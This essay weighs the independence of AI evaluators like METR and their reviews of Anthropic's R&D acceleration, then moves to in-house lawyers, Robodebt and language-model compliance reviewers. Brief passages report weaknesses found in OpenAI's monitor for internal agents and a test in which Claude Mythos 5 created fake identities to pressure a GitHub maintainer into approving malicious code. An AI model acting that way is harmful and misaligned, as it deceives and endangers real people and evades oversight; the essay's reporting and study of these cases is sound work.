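The number matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 version's two conditions for meeting the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the change must plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

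In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

METR published its own estimate of the speed-up on the same day. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports most of the figures in this table. The figures compare recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one.

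| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| One leading indicator in Anthropic's private report | 1.97 |

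METR said the figure of 1.4 may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. It also warned that Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, and that a higher score may not mean a similar gain on real work.

Much of the dispute seems to be about wording. If the uncertainty in the index is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about one half. A reviewer who requires a probability of 0.33 to declare a threshold crossed would do so on this evidence, while one who requires 0.6 would not. METR's "plausible" and Anthropic's "not yet" could therefore describe nearly the same estimate, particularly as Anthropic itself used "plausible" in the private report. An early warning is supposed to come before anyone is sure, which favours METR's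 reading. The public could learn of the difference between Anthropic's two versions only because an outsider had read both.

The two organisations may also have been measuring different things. METR compared the present with the past, while Anthropic's public statement, as Benzinga reports it, compared research with AI to research without it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. On those figures, AI alone hasn't doubled the rate of progress, and Anthropic's public statement would have been correct even in October. Anthropic could still have crossed the threshold, because the policy only requires that the doubling plausibly comes from AI.

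"Research" and "progress" are different quantities as well. Cotra explains that capabilities depend on both computing power and better methods. Let *c* be the rate of improvement that comes from more computing power and *m* the rate that comes from better methods. Doubling the total while *c* stays the same requires *m* to grow by a factor of

2 + *c*/*m*.

If *c* is between half of *m* and all of it, that factor is between 2.5 and 3, which matches Cotra's rough figure. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the factor, or 4 to 9 times. So a company whose researchers work four times as fast might still progress at less than twice the old rate.

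Cotra suggests that the true speed-up in labour may be about 10, but says this estimate is very uncertain. Cotra also notes that it fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, which put the figure at about 12. But METR had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, and informal reports are no better as evidence.

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She concluded in a personal post that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, whereas the colleagues who had seen that evidence called this only plausible. The two judgments don't necessarily conflict, because she was writing in November about a situation her colleagues had assessed as of July. Anthropic's position had also shifted. Cotra reports that the documents for its planned public offering, published the same week as her post, said it "may imminently meet" the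 threshold. The possibility of lawsuits for understating a risk to investors may have made Anthropic more cautious there than in its August report, though its systems had also had three more months to improve.

It is unclear which answer would have suited Anthropic. Rapid progress might attract investors, but crossing a safety threshold would attract scrutiny, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

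### Whose evidence METR used

METR has come to depend more on the developer's own evidence, partly because its tests have become too easy. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results, and wrote that it would need more hard tasks to do so. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic had provided a small amount of extra evidence that supported METR's view of the model's capabilities.

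For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on evidence from Anthropic (the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee) and on what it already knew about earlier models. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. For the November assessment, METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

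METR therefore had less chance of catching errors in Anthropic's measurements. In the experiment with mock detectives, neutral listeners leaned towards the view of whoever had done the questioning. Anthropic's employees may likewise give METR a slanted picture, even in good faith, because they choose which benchmarks to run and which internal figures to keep. But someone would have to alter many records consistently to fool a team that spends eleven weeks comparing data and interviewing the people who produced it.

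Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the extra access raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 by adding recent internal models. From the public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and that its rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which outsiders could not have worked out from release dates.

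### Vetoes, edits and redactions

METR's agreements have given companies different kinds of control over what it publishes.

| METR's work in 2026 | The company's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Report on four developers, May | Redact non-public information, or withdraw silently; no right to approve the report | The developers removed some supporting details |
| Summary on Mythos 5.1, September | Review and edit | METR approved the final wording |
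| Review of misalignment risk, October | Veto publication, or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing; METR made minor changes after its feedback |
| Assessment of the speed-up, November | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had little information that Anthropic might want to hide when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal report and described their review as fairly lightweight. The evaluators in November, by contrast, had seen training data, forecasts and unreleased scores. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's freedom, because reviewers who see no confidential information have nothing to redact.

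A veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because reviewers who know that the company can block publication may soften a criticism before anyone asks them to. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text, but readers can't know from this what they might have written without the veto.

When a company can redact the evidence in a review, the reviewer can still publish an unwelcome verdict, but readers may be unable to check it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of how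 fast methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

Anthropic's reason is believable. A competitor could use a list of the methods that had worked best, and a company that wants AI development to slow down has another reason not to help others go faster. But the same explanation would also cover embarrassing evidence that happened to be commercially useful, and only Anthropic and METR can tell how much of that there was.

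Redactions can mislead readers even when every remaining sentence is true. Suppose six of ten indicators suggest that progress has more than doubled and four suggest that it hasn't. If the company removes four of the six and one of the four, readers see two indicators for a doubling and three against, and have reason to doubt a reviewer who reached the right conclusion. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose its redactions this way. Mowshowitz suspects that the redacted evidence strengthened the case for a speed-up, while METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

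METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. This is far better than deleting material without telling readers. METR also removed material from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. Sato, a METR employee, later listed the removals in an online discussion and wrote that none had affected the conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for that, but they know what kind of material is missing.

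Anthropic also influenced the scope of METR's review. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The company can't have been reacting to a bad finding, though it may have had its own idea of what METR would find. As a result, METR's report could not cover a subject that matters to anyone judging a developer's commitment to safety.

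### What METR wrote about its relationships

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, describes how METR's relationships with companies affected its work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, giving METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company before it wrote the public one.

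The companies could withdraw without public notice until they approved the use of their non-public information. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and then left. If companies are more likely to leave when the findings are bad, the published results will look better than results for the whole industry would.

METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it called this judgment subjective. It set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to them. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this had influenced both the terms it offered and smaller decisions.

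Leaving out a weak, irrelevant claim is ordinary good practice. An omission is doubtful if METR would have printed the same claim about a company whose cooperation it didn't need. METR wrote that it stood by its conclusions, and it may well be right, but the theory of moral seduction predicts that reviewers will underestimate how much such pressures have influenced them. In the experiment with buyers' and sellers' agents, the agents noticed only about an eighth of the bias in their valuations.

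The admission is unusual. Few of the hired auditors in New York have published anything similar about their clients, and a reviewer that wanted only to please companies would have had no reason to write it. A commenter on METR's online summary drew a harsher conclusion: "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator."

According to METR, the terms had improved, since earlier agreements had required it to submit certain reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication for notice, not approval. But the improvement was not steady, as Anthropic had a veto over the review published in October, five months after METR had praised an agreement without one. METR expected different terms in future.

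### Evaluators inside the labs

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that information and publish reasoned conclusions about it. The six-member team has company hardware, office space, and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions.

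METR's November report appeared three weeks later, and Anthropic had removed most of the report's best evidence. Even if each redaction is narrow, the redactions together may remove most of what a reader needs to check the verdict. However, work on the report began in August, so the report may not show how the new arrangement will operate.

Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a large consulting firm, as evaluators, and was in early talks with the AI company Hugging Face. These evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Unlike METR, Accenture earns its money from client fees. If it hopes to sell more work to Anthropic, or to companies that use Anthropic's models, DeAngelo's theory applies to it much as it does to an accounting firm. But Accenture has many clients outside the AI industry, so losing Anthropic's goodwill would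 hurt it less than it would hurt an evaluator that studies only a handful of labs.

Using several evaluators reduces the influence of any one of them only if their work overlaps. If each examines a different subject, readers can't compare their verdicts or tell a lenient evaluator from one who was given a safe subject. A lab could instead ask two evaluators the same question and commit in advance to publishing both answers. That would also give readers some check on conclusions whose evidence stays confidential.

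### Money, jobs and friends

Chan and Huamani report that METR relies on donations and accepts no compensation from the companies it evaluates. However, it accepts access and free tokens, the units in which developers measure use of their models. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided these, and that it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. For the November assessment, it used most of the tokens to analyse data.

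Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the standard for financial independence better than an auditor who charges a fee would. Operational independence is harder to achieve, because METR can't assess a company's unreleased models or internal data unless the company grants it access. METR noted in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. A lab can therefore punish a strict evaluator by withholding access, even if it pays the evaluator nothing.

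Donations can also compromise an evaluator's independence. A donor may hold shares in an AI company or want governments to treat AI in a particular way, and an evaluator with only a few donors could fear displeasing them, much as an auditor fears displeasing a client. If the same donor also supports a lab's founders or the groups that its safety staff come from, the evaluator and the lab may share assumptions that neither thinks to question. A statement that the lab paid nothing doesn't address these risks, but evaluators could address some of them by disclosing their main donors and those donors' stakes in AI companies.

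Evaluators and labs also hire from the same small pool. One member of METR's November team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict check the person's work. The check would catch visible errors but might miss a choice about which question to pursue in an interview. Job offers don't always produce leniency. State bank supervisors were stricter when their examiners left for finance more often. An evaluator who wants a job at a lab might try to impress it by finding something its staff had missed.

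Embedded evaluators will probably form more friendships with lab staff, and friendships are harder to disclose than job offers. They may matter less than critics fear, since the agents in the valuation experiment were considerably biased whether or not they had chatted with their clients. That experiment lasted only minutes, so it can't rule out a larger effect from months at a lab. But it suggests that moving evaluators to another building would leave much of the bias in place.

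Evaluators may also lean against the labs. METR's stated purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and a finding of danger brings it more attention than a finding of safety. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that the team went looking for one. But eleven weeks among people who believed in the speed-up may have made the team more willing to believe in it. Mowshowitz and Cotra both based their arguments on METR's report, so their agreement with it adds little independent support.

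Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the underlying difficulty is a lack of settled methods for measuring whether AI might escape human control. Companies seldom make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, so an evaluator who "verifies" a company's claim is mostly adding another opinion. She thinks standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgments whose basis they cannot see. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would not solve this, since an evaluator with no ties would still give an opinion that outsiders could not check.

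Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was still worth having, and suggested that the US Congress demand the full version. A congressional committee would not need Anthropic's goodwill, but it would need people who could interpret the data, and most of them work for the labs or for evaluators.

### OpenAI and a government evaluator

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. Both sides agreed that the vulnerabilities had existed. Whether they still exist is a factual question, but the outside testers can answer it only if OpenAI lets them test again.

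Government evaluators have more secure funding than a nonprofit and don't sell anything to labs, but they can have a stake in a finding too. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had created fake identities during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model used them to pressure a real person who maintained a software project on GitHub to approve malicious code. The Institute, which ran the test, says its own investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

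METR had evaluated the same model in June and noticed it misreading subtle instructions and making poor choices in open-ended research. The two evaluations tested different things, so the fact that METR reported no such deception doesn't mean it was more lenient. Anthropic had reason to play the incident down because it had built the model, and so did the Institute, because the model had reached a member of the public through its test. An investigator from outside both organisations would have been better placed to judge how much harm the test had done.

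## In-house lawyers and compliance staff

Many AI systems never get an outside review, and only the company's own lawyers and compliance staff assess them before launch. Apart from the AI labs' risk reports, outsiders learn about these internal reviews mainly from surveys, in which reviewers describe their own work, and from public inquiries, which can demand the files after something has gone wrong.

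### The client and the paper trail

A company lawyer's client is the company. The lawyer has to advise it, keep its confidences and act in its interests, within limits set by professional rules. The legal ethics scholars Richard Moorhead and Steven Vaughan explain in *The Tournament of Influence* (The Practice, 2019) that in England and Wales, protecting the rule of law and the administration of justice comes first, but in-house lawyers often think their duty is to put the organisation first.

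A lawyer who finds a client the best lawful way to launch a product is doing the job properly, but that job differs from neutrally assessing whether the launch is legal. "What is our best argument?" and "Is this legal?" can have different answers, and a manager who asked the first may later quote the reply as if it answered the second.

Legal privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court if the client was seeking legal advice. The details vary by country, but privilege generally protects the advice and not the underlying facts. If an engineer finds that a hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.7, asking a lawyer about it does not make the number privileged. The company has a better claim to privilege if the lawyer commissioned the test to give advice. Opponents in a lawsuit can often demand internal documents that are not privileged, so an employee's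 email calling the tool discriminatory may end up as evidence.

Suppose a company has used a hiring tool for a year and thinks there is a 20% chance that the tool unlawfully disadvantages one group. If it does, applicants have a 10% chance of proving it without an internal record and a 50% chance with a written test result. If they proved it, claims would cost the company $1 million for past applicants and $4 million for future applicants. The test costs $20,000 and would certainly find the fault if there is one. Fixing the fault would cost $100,000 and prevent the future claims.

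| The company's choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| No test | 20% × 10% × $5 million = $100,000 |
| A test that a court can see | $20,000 + 20% × ($100,000 + 50% × $1 million) = $140,000 |
| A test that privilege keeps out of court | $20,000 + 20% × ($100,000 + 10% × $1 million) = $60,000 |

On these invented figures, a company that counts only its own costs will test the tool only if it expects privilege to hold. This is a good argument for privilege, because future applicants then get a repaired tool. But privilege hurts the applicants the tool has already rejected, whose chance of proving their case stays at 10% instead of rising to 50%. Law firms that advertise privileged AI audits, such as Luminos.Law, are in effect selling the third option.

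Fear of creating evidence can also affect what a company records and what it calls compliant. A lawyer may advise against recording applicants' race, ask colleagues to call rather than write, or leave a critical memo as a draft. *Who Audits the Auditors?* cites interviews by Holstein and colleagues in which people who build machine-learning products complained that they lacked the data to check for unfairness and had no process to look for problems in advance. Legal caution could be one cause, because the records needed for a fairness test would also help a plaintiff, but cost and privacy rules could have the same effect.

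The same field scan lists internal review teams at Facebook, Microsoft, Google, Snap and Twitter, but only 12 of its 152 survey respondents had worked on a first-party audit. Surveys of in-house lawyers are much larger, though probably few of those lawyers were reviewing AI.

### What in-house lawyers report

*Mapping the moral compass* reports a survey of 400 in-house lawyers in England and Wales who worked in business, government and the third sector (charities and similar bodies). More than a quarter were general counsel, the most senior lawyers in their organisations. Moorhead and Vaughan's account combines the survey with interviews of 67 in-house lawyers and senior compliance staff.

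| What the lawyers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Achieving what the organisation wants has to be their main priority | 65% |
| The organisation has acted against legal advice on important matters | Almost half |
| The organisation asks them, at least sometimes, to advise on ethically or legally debatable actions | 40% |
| Lawyers should identify loopholes that benefit the business | 36% |
| Commercial desirability matters more than legal judgment when the two are in tension | 12% |
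| Lawyers should avoid saying "no", even when they have no lawful alternative to suggest | 9% |

Acting against legal advice is not always illegal, since lawyers also advise against things that are merely risky. The 9% of lawyers who would avoid saying "no" are more worrying than they look if managers can choose which lawyer to ask. A department of five lawyers drawn at random from this sample has about a 38% chance of including at least one of them. A manager who knows the team well could go to that lawyer for a favorable opinion.

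According to The Global Legal Post's *In-house lawyers' ethics under pressure, study finds*, respondents generally put the client's interest ahead of independence and legality, which the researchers called inconsistent with professional codes. In a later report by Vaughan and Moorhead with a legal services company, 26% of in-house lawyers saw tension between how they and their businesses respected obligations to uphold the rule of law (The Lawyer Mag's *Many in-house counsel don’t see eye to eye with businesses*). Vaughan and Moorhead produced both findings, so the second does not do much to confirm the first independently.

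Moorhead and Vaughan describe office life as a "tournament of influence". Lawyers can stop a bad plan only if colleagues consult them and listen, and colleagues prefer lawyers who are helpful. Each "no" uses up some goodwill, so lawyers look for ways to avoid saying it. They can present the facts in a way that makes the legal test easier to pass, answer a narrower question, or mention a reservation without pressing it. One interviewee blamed "shouty man syndrome", in which the lawyer gives in to a colleague who is shouting for an urgent answer.

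Moorhead and Vaughan illustrate the problem with an imaginary ride-hailing company whose chief executive wants to alter its app so that officials cannot book rides to check on the company. The company's lawyer thinks a prosecution would be slightly more likely to succeed than fail, but that prosecutors probably won't bring one. The lawyer could call the plan extremely risky, or could write that it faces no insuperable legal barrier. If the chief executive has asked only about clear legal barriers, the second response answers the question and is arguably true. The board, which sees the answer but perhaps not the question, may take it as approval.

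The researchers could not observe misconduct, so they used established questionnaires as indicators of it. Lawyers who saw exploiting legal uncertainty as part of their role scored worse, and those more committed to independence scored better. The survey can't show whether certain jobs change lawyers' attitudes or attract lawyers who already hold them. It also can't show how many of the lawyers' verdicts were wrong.

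Reports of pressure are hard to interpret as well. A lawyer who has adopted the company's point of view may report no pressure because she no longer feels any. One interviewee thought that lawyers on a long project would inevitably "go native to an extent". Interviewees from industries with a history of scandals tended to think that their employers valued lawyers' independence. This suggests that employers can strengthen that independence, but those employers also had the most reason to tell their lawyers that they valued it.

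### Legal advice on Robodebt

Lawyers in the public sector reported more ethical pressure than those in business, according to Legal Futures' *Major study*. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits, left an unusually full record of how such pressure can work. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023.

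Robodebt automated a calculation that anyone could do with a pocket calculator, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains. It did not use machine learning. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the department asked for proof that they had not under-reported. Without that proof, it demanded repayment.

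Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income during 13 fortnights on benefits. The calculation spread their earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each, so they appeared to have hidden $13,000. In 2014 Human Services compared averaged debts with debts its staff worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, so the legal question was whether an annual average could prove a debt by itself.

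Several lawyers considered that question over five years. Most of the details in this table come from the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). "Social Services" is the separate department responsible for welfare policy and law.

| Date | Who gave the view | View of averaging | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Social Services lawyers | It might not be consistent with the legislation | Officials passed on objections, but a Cabinet committee approved a paper that left them out |
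| January 2017 | Human Services lawyers | There were reasonable arguments for it | The note stayed a draft |
| January 2017 | A Social Services lawyer | It was acceptable as a last resort | The department used the advice to defend the scheme |
| March 2017 | A member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals | It was unlawful | Human Services did not appeal, and the scheme continued |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm hired by Social Services | It was unlawful | The department paid the bill but never had the draft finalised |
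| March 2019 | The Australian Government Solicitor | A woman challenging her debt had good prospects | After five months, Human Services sought a further opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | It could not prove a debt by itself | The government stopped relying on it in November |

Human Services had no legal advice on its use of averaging until January 2017, about 18 months after the scheme began. It did not seek any when Social Services objected in 2015. SBS reports that one former Social Services official called the 2014 advice "as definitive as I've ever seen". When Social Services objected, a Human Services official removed every mention of averaging and new legislation from a draft brief. A reference to possible legislation returned in the version the minister signed, but the Cabinet paper mentioned neither averaging nor legislation and promised that the way the department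 assessed income would not change, so nobody had to refute the lawyers.

By January 2017 newspapers were attacking the robodebt scheme, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was looking into it. Social Services asked for new advice from Anne Pulford, a lawyer who had also worked on the 2014 advice. This time she wrote that officials could use averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that the second advice was wrong and inconsistent with the first, and that pressure had influenced it. Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, reports that Pulford had felt pressure to meet "the departmental business need" for a legal justification.

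Pulford worked on both pieces of advice, so a difference in expertise does not explain the reversal. This is only one case, and only the second request described averaging as a last resort, though the Royal Commission thought that distinction made no legal difference.

The Ombudsman asked Social Services for its legal advice in February. The department engaged in opinion shopping among opinions it already had, first sending only the favourable advice from 2017. It supplied the 2014 advice after a second request, with an explanation that the Royal Commission called dishonest. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the acting Ombudsman accepted the department's position against his own team's recommendation. Both departments went on citing his report to defend the scheme.

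In July 2017 a leading barrister, Peter Hanks, argued at a conference that averaging was inconsistent with the law. Human Services had registered nine staff to attend, and one of its lawyers emailed a summary to the chief counsel's office as Hanks spoke. The chief counsel told the department's secretary, its most senior official, that none of the criticisms was new and that the media team was watching for coverage. The secretary wrote "Noted" on a printed copy. The chief counsel did not specifically ask anyone to check whether Hanks was right.

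Social Services finally sought outside advice in 2018, after an official, Kristin Lumley, had pressed for it. Clayton Utz sent a draft in August advising that the scheme was unlawful. Only the department, as the paying client, could decide what to do with the advice, and the draft went no further than middle management for over a year. The department's secretary by then was Kathryn Campbell, who had run Human Services when the scheme began. Anna Fredericks, a Social Services lawyer, testified that people had a "reticence or fear" about giving Campbell unwelcome news (The Canberra Times).

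Lawsuits by people with debts finally forced the government to deal with the issue. In February 2019, a Ms Masterton took Human Services to the Federal Court. The department asked the Australian Government Solicitor about her prospects, and that advice led to the request for the Solicitor-General's opinion. Deanna Amato brought a second case in June. Clayton Utz had already given the government much the same advice, but ignoring it now risked a public defeat in court.

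Appeals to the tribunal had not created the same risk. Terry Carney, the tribunal member who ruled against averaging in March 2017, told the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal had dealt with only 0.05% of the unlawful debts. According to the Law Society Journal, the government eventually repaid more than A$720 million on about 430,000 debts. If Carney's percentage applies to those debts, a little over 200 reached the tribunal.

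### Two inquiries into one lawyer

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading Social Services in 2015 and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, including Campbell and Human Services chief counsel Annette Musolino, had not.

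The two commissions disagreed about events over a few days in January 2017. On a Saturday, the deputy secretary responsible for the scheme emailed Musolino about a possible class action. She was not sure the department needed outside legal advice yet and did not want to "scare the horses". Musolino replied that evening that nobody had given legal advice on the whole process and that the department could consider getting some.

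On Monday Musolino recommended a full review "if the department wants assurance on the legal issues". She listed seven questions, including whether averaging was lawful without other evidence of income. She sent the email to the deputy secretary who oversaw the legal division, not the one responsible for the scheme. The review never happened, and the deputy secretary who received her email said years later that the issue had probably just disappeared.

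The Royal Commission thought Musolino must have known that the legal arguments for averaging were weak. It inferred that she did not say so clearly because her superiors did not want to hear it. The Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that she had thought the scheme's legality was arguable but had not known how weak the case for it was. It noted that she was not a specialist in welfare law, was working around the clock, and had recommended the right step to someone with authority.

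The Anti-Corruption Commission had to decide whether Musolino's conduct was corrupt, a narrower question than whether she had done her job well. But the two bodies also disagreed about what she had believed. They had mostly the same documents, though the later inquiry also questioned 39 people in private hearings.

The Anti-Corruption Commission took the Ombudsman's acceptance of the scheme as a sign that the legal position had seemed arguable at the time. The Ombudsman did know about the press criticism and the March tribunal decision, but the Commission found in the same report that an official had intentionally misled him, which weakens its argument.

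The Anti-Corruption Commission's independence had also come into question. In April 2024 it decided not to investigate any of the six. Its Inspector then found that the Commissioner had mismanaged a declared conflict of interest involving one of them. A retired judge reconsidered the decision, and a deputy commissioner without such a conflict ran the investigation.

Even on the account more favourable to Musolino, her position affected what she did. The Anti-Corruption Commission thought she had probably sensed that the deputy secretary responsible for the scheme did not want this recommendation, and inferred that Musolino had left the deputy secretary off the email for that reason. Musolino testified that she would not have been "brave enough" to confront the deputy secretary directly. She said she would have pushed harder had she believed there was a real problem, but the review was meant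 to find out whether there was one.

Inquiries like these can show what people wrote and who received it, which surveys cannot, but they are less reliable about motives. The witnesses had careers and reputations to protect, and by 2025 they were trying to remember emails from eight years earlier. The investigators knew the outcome, which makes old warnings look clearer than they may have been. Robodebt also involved government departments under pressure from ministers to save money, so it is only an analogy for a company that wants to launch a product.

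### The case for insiders

Robodebt also shows why inside reviewers are valuable. Social Services lawyers identified the central flaw in November 2014, four months before the Cabinet committee approved the scheme and more than four years before Masterton sued. Outsiders could hardly have found it then, because the proposal was confidential. If officials had followed the advice, the government could have avoided all the debts based solely on averaging.

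Insiders also notice undocumented problems, and an auditor who visits once a year might never meet the staff who notice them. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, worried that the process did not collect enough information to establish a debt. She raised this with her supervisor and a help desk in early 2016, then with her directors, and in January 2017 with the secretary. The Royal Commission found that the secretary failed to engage with her concerns.

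An insider's objection can stop a launch, as Amazon's internal review of its hiring algorithm did, whereas regulators and journalists usually get involved after people have been harmed. A company can change a system during design without admitting anything, so a lawyer who is involved early may achieve more with a quiet suggestion than an outsider would with a damning report.

An in-house lawyer can sometimes stop more unlawful projects by being accommodating, because colleagues then tell her about more of them. Suppose a company plans 20 unlawful projects. An accommodating lawyer hears about all of them and stops half, or 10. A strict lawyer stops 90% of the projects she hears about, but colleagues avoid her and bring her only 10, so she stops 9. Moorhead and Vaughan report that in-house lawyers fear being avoided in this way. But if the company required legal review before every launch,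 the strict lawyer would stop 18 projects and the accommodating one would still stop only 10.

Scandals are also a poor guide to how often insiders fail. If a legal department stops nine of ten unlawful launches, the public may hear only about the tenth, and an inquiry will study that one. Moorhead and Vaughan found that some but not all in-house lawyers actively tried to prevent problems. Their successes usually stay confidential, so outsiders can rarely check a company's claims about them.

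Better records would make insiders' work easier to check. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that within three months of receiving draft legal advice, a department should either have it finalised or document its decision not to and the reasons. Under that rule, someone at Social Services would have had to do one or the other with the Clayton Utz draft by mid-November 2018, ten months before the Solicitor-General gave his opinion. An official could still have recorded a poor reason for doing nothing, but investigators would have known who gave it.

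## Language models as compliance reviewers

A language model has no salary or career to protect, so it wouldn't face the pressure that the Robodebt lawyers described. It is also fast and cheap. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that assessing one system under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, can take two and a half days and cost €7,500. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to compare a system with five AI and privacy policies in under two minutes, for about $3. But people still have to choose the model, write its instructions and supply the documents it reads, and any of them may have an interest in the result.

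### How close models come to legal experts

AIReg-Bench, first released in October 2025, tests whether models assess compliance with the AI Act as legal experts do. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that score borrowers or job applicants. Real compliance documents are mostly confidential, so Marino and colleagues had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, write fictional ones. The model invented systems for eight uses, planned how each would meet or breach one of five articles of the Act, and wrote a matching excerpt of technical documentation. The researchers steered a third of the 120 excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

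The reviewers were six legal experts, all law students, law graduates or qualified lawyers. Three of them scored each excerpt from 1 (very probably breaches the article) to 5 (very probably complies).

The experts had no stake in these fictional companies, but they agreed only moderately. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.651. One excerpt, on risk management for a credit-scoring system, received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, whose biases were −0.92 and +0.60. Leaving them out raises alpha to 0.786.

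Those biases seem to be in points on the five-point scale. If so, the two experts were about 1.5 points apart, or roughly one standard deviation of all 360 scores. In the experiment by Murrie and colleagues, the largest gap between prosecution and defence experts was 0.85 standard deviations. The comparison is rough, since it uses the two most unusual of six reviewers. Still, a company that could choose the lenient expert over the strict one might gain as much from that choice as from an allegiance effect. And if a company's lawyer and a regulator disagree about a system, their positions may not be the cause, because two neutral experts might also have disagreed.

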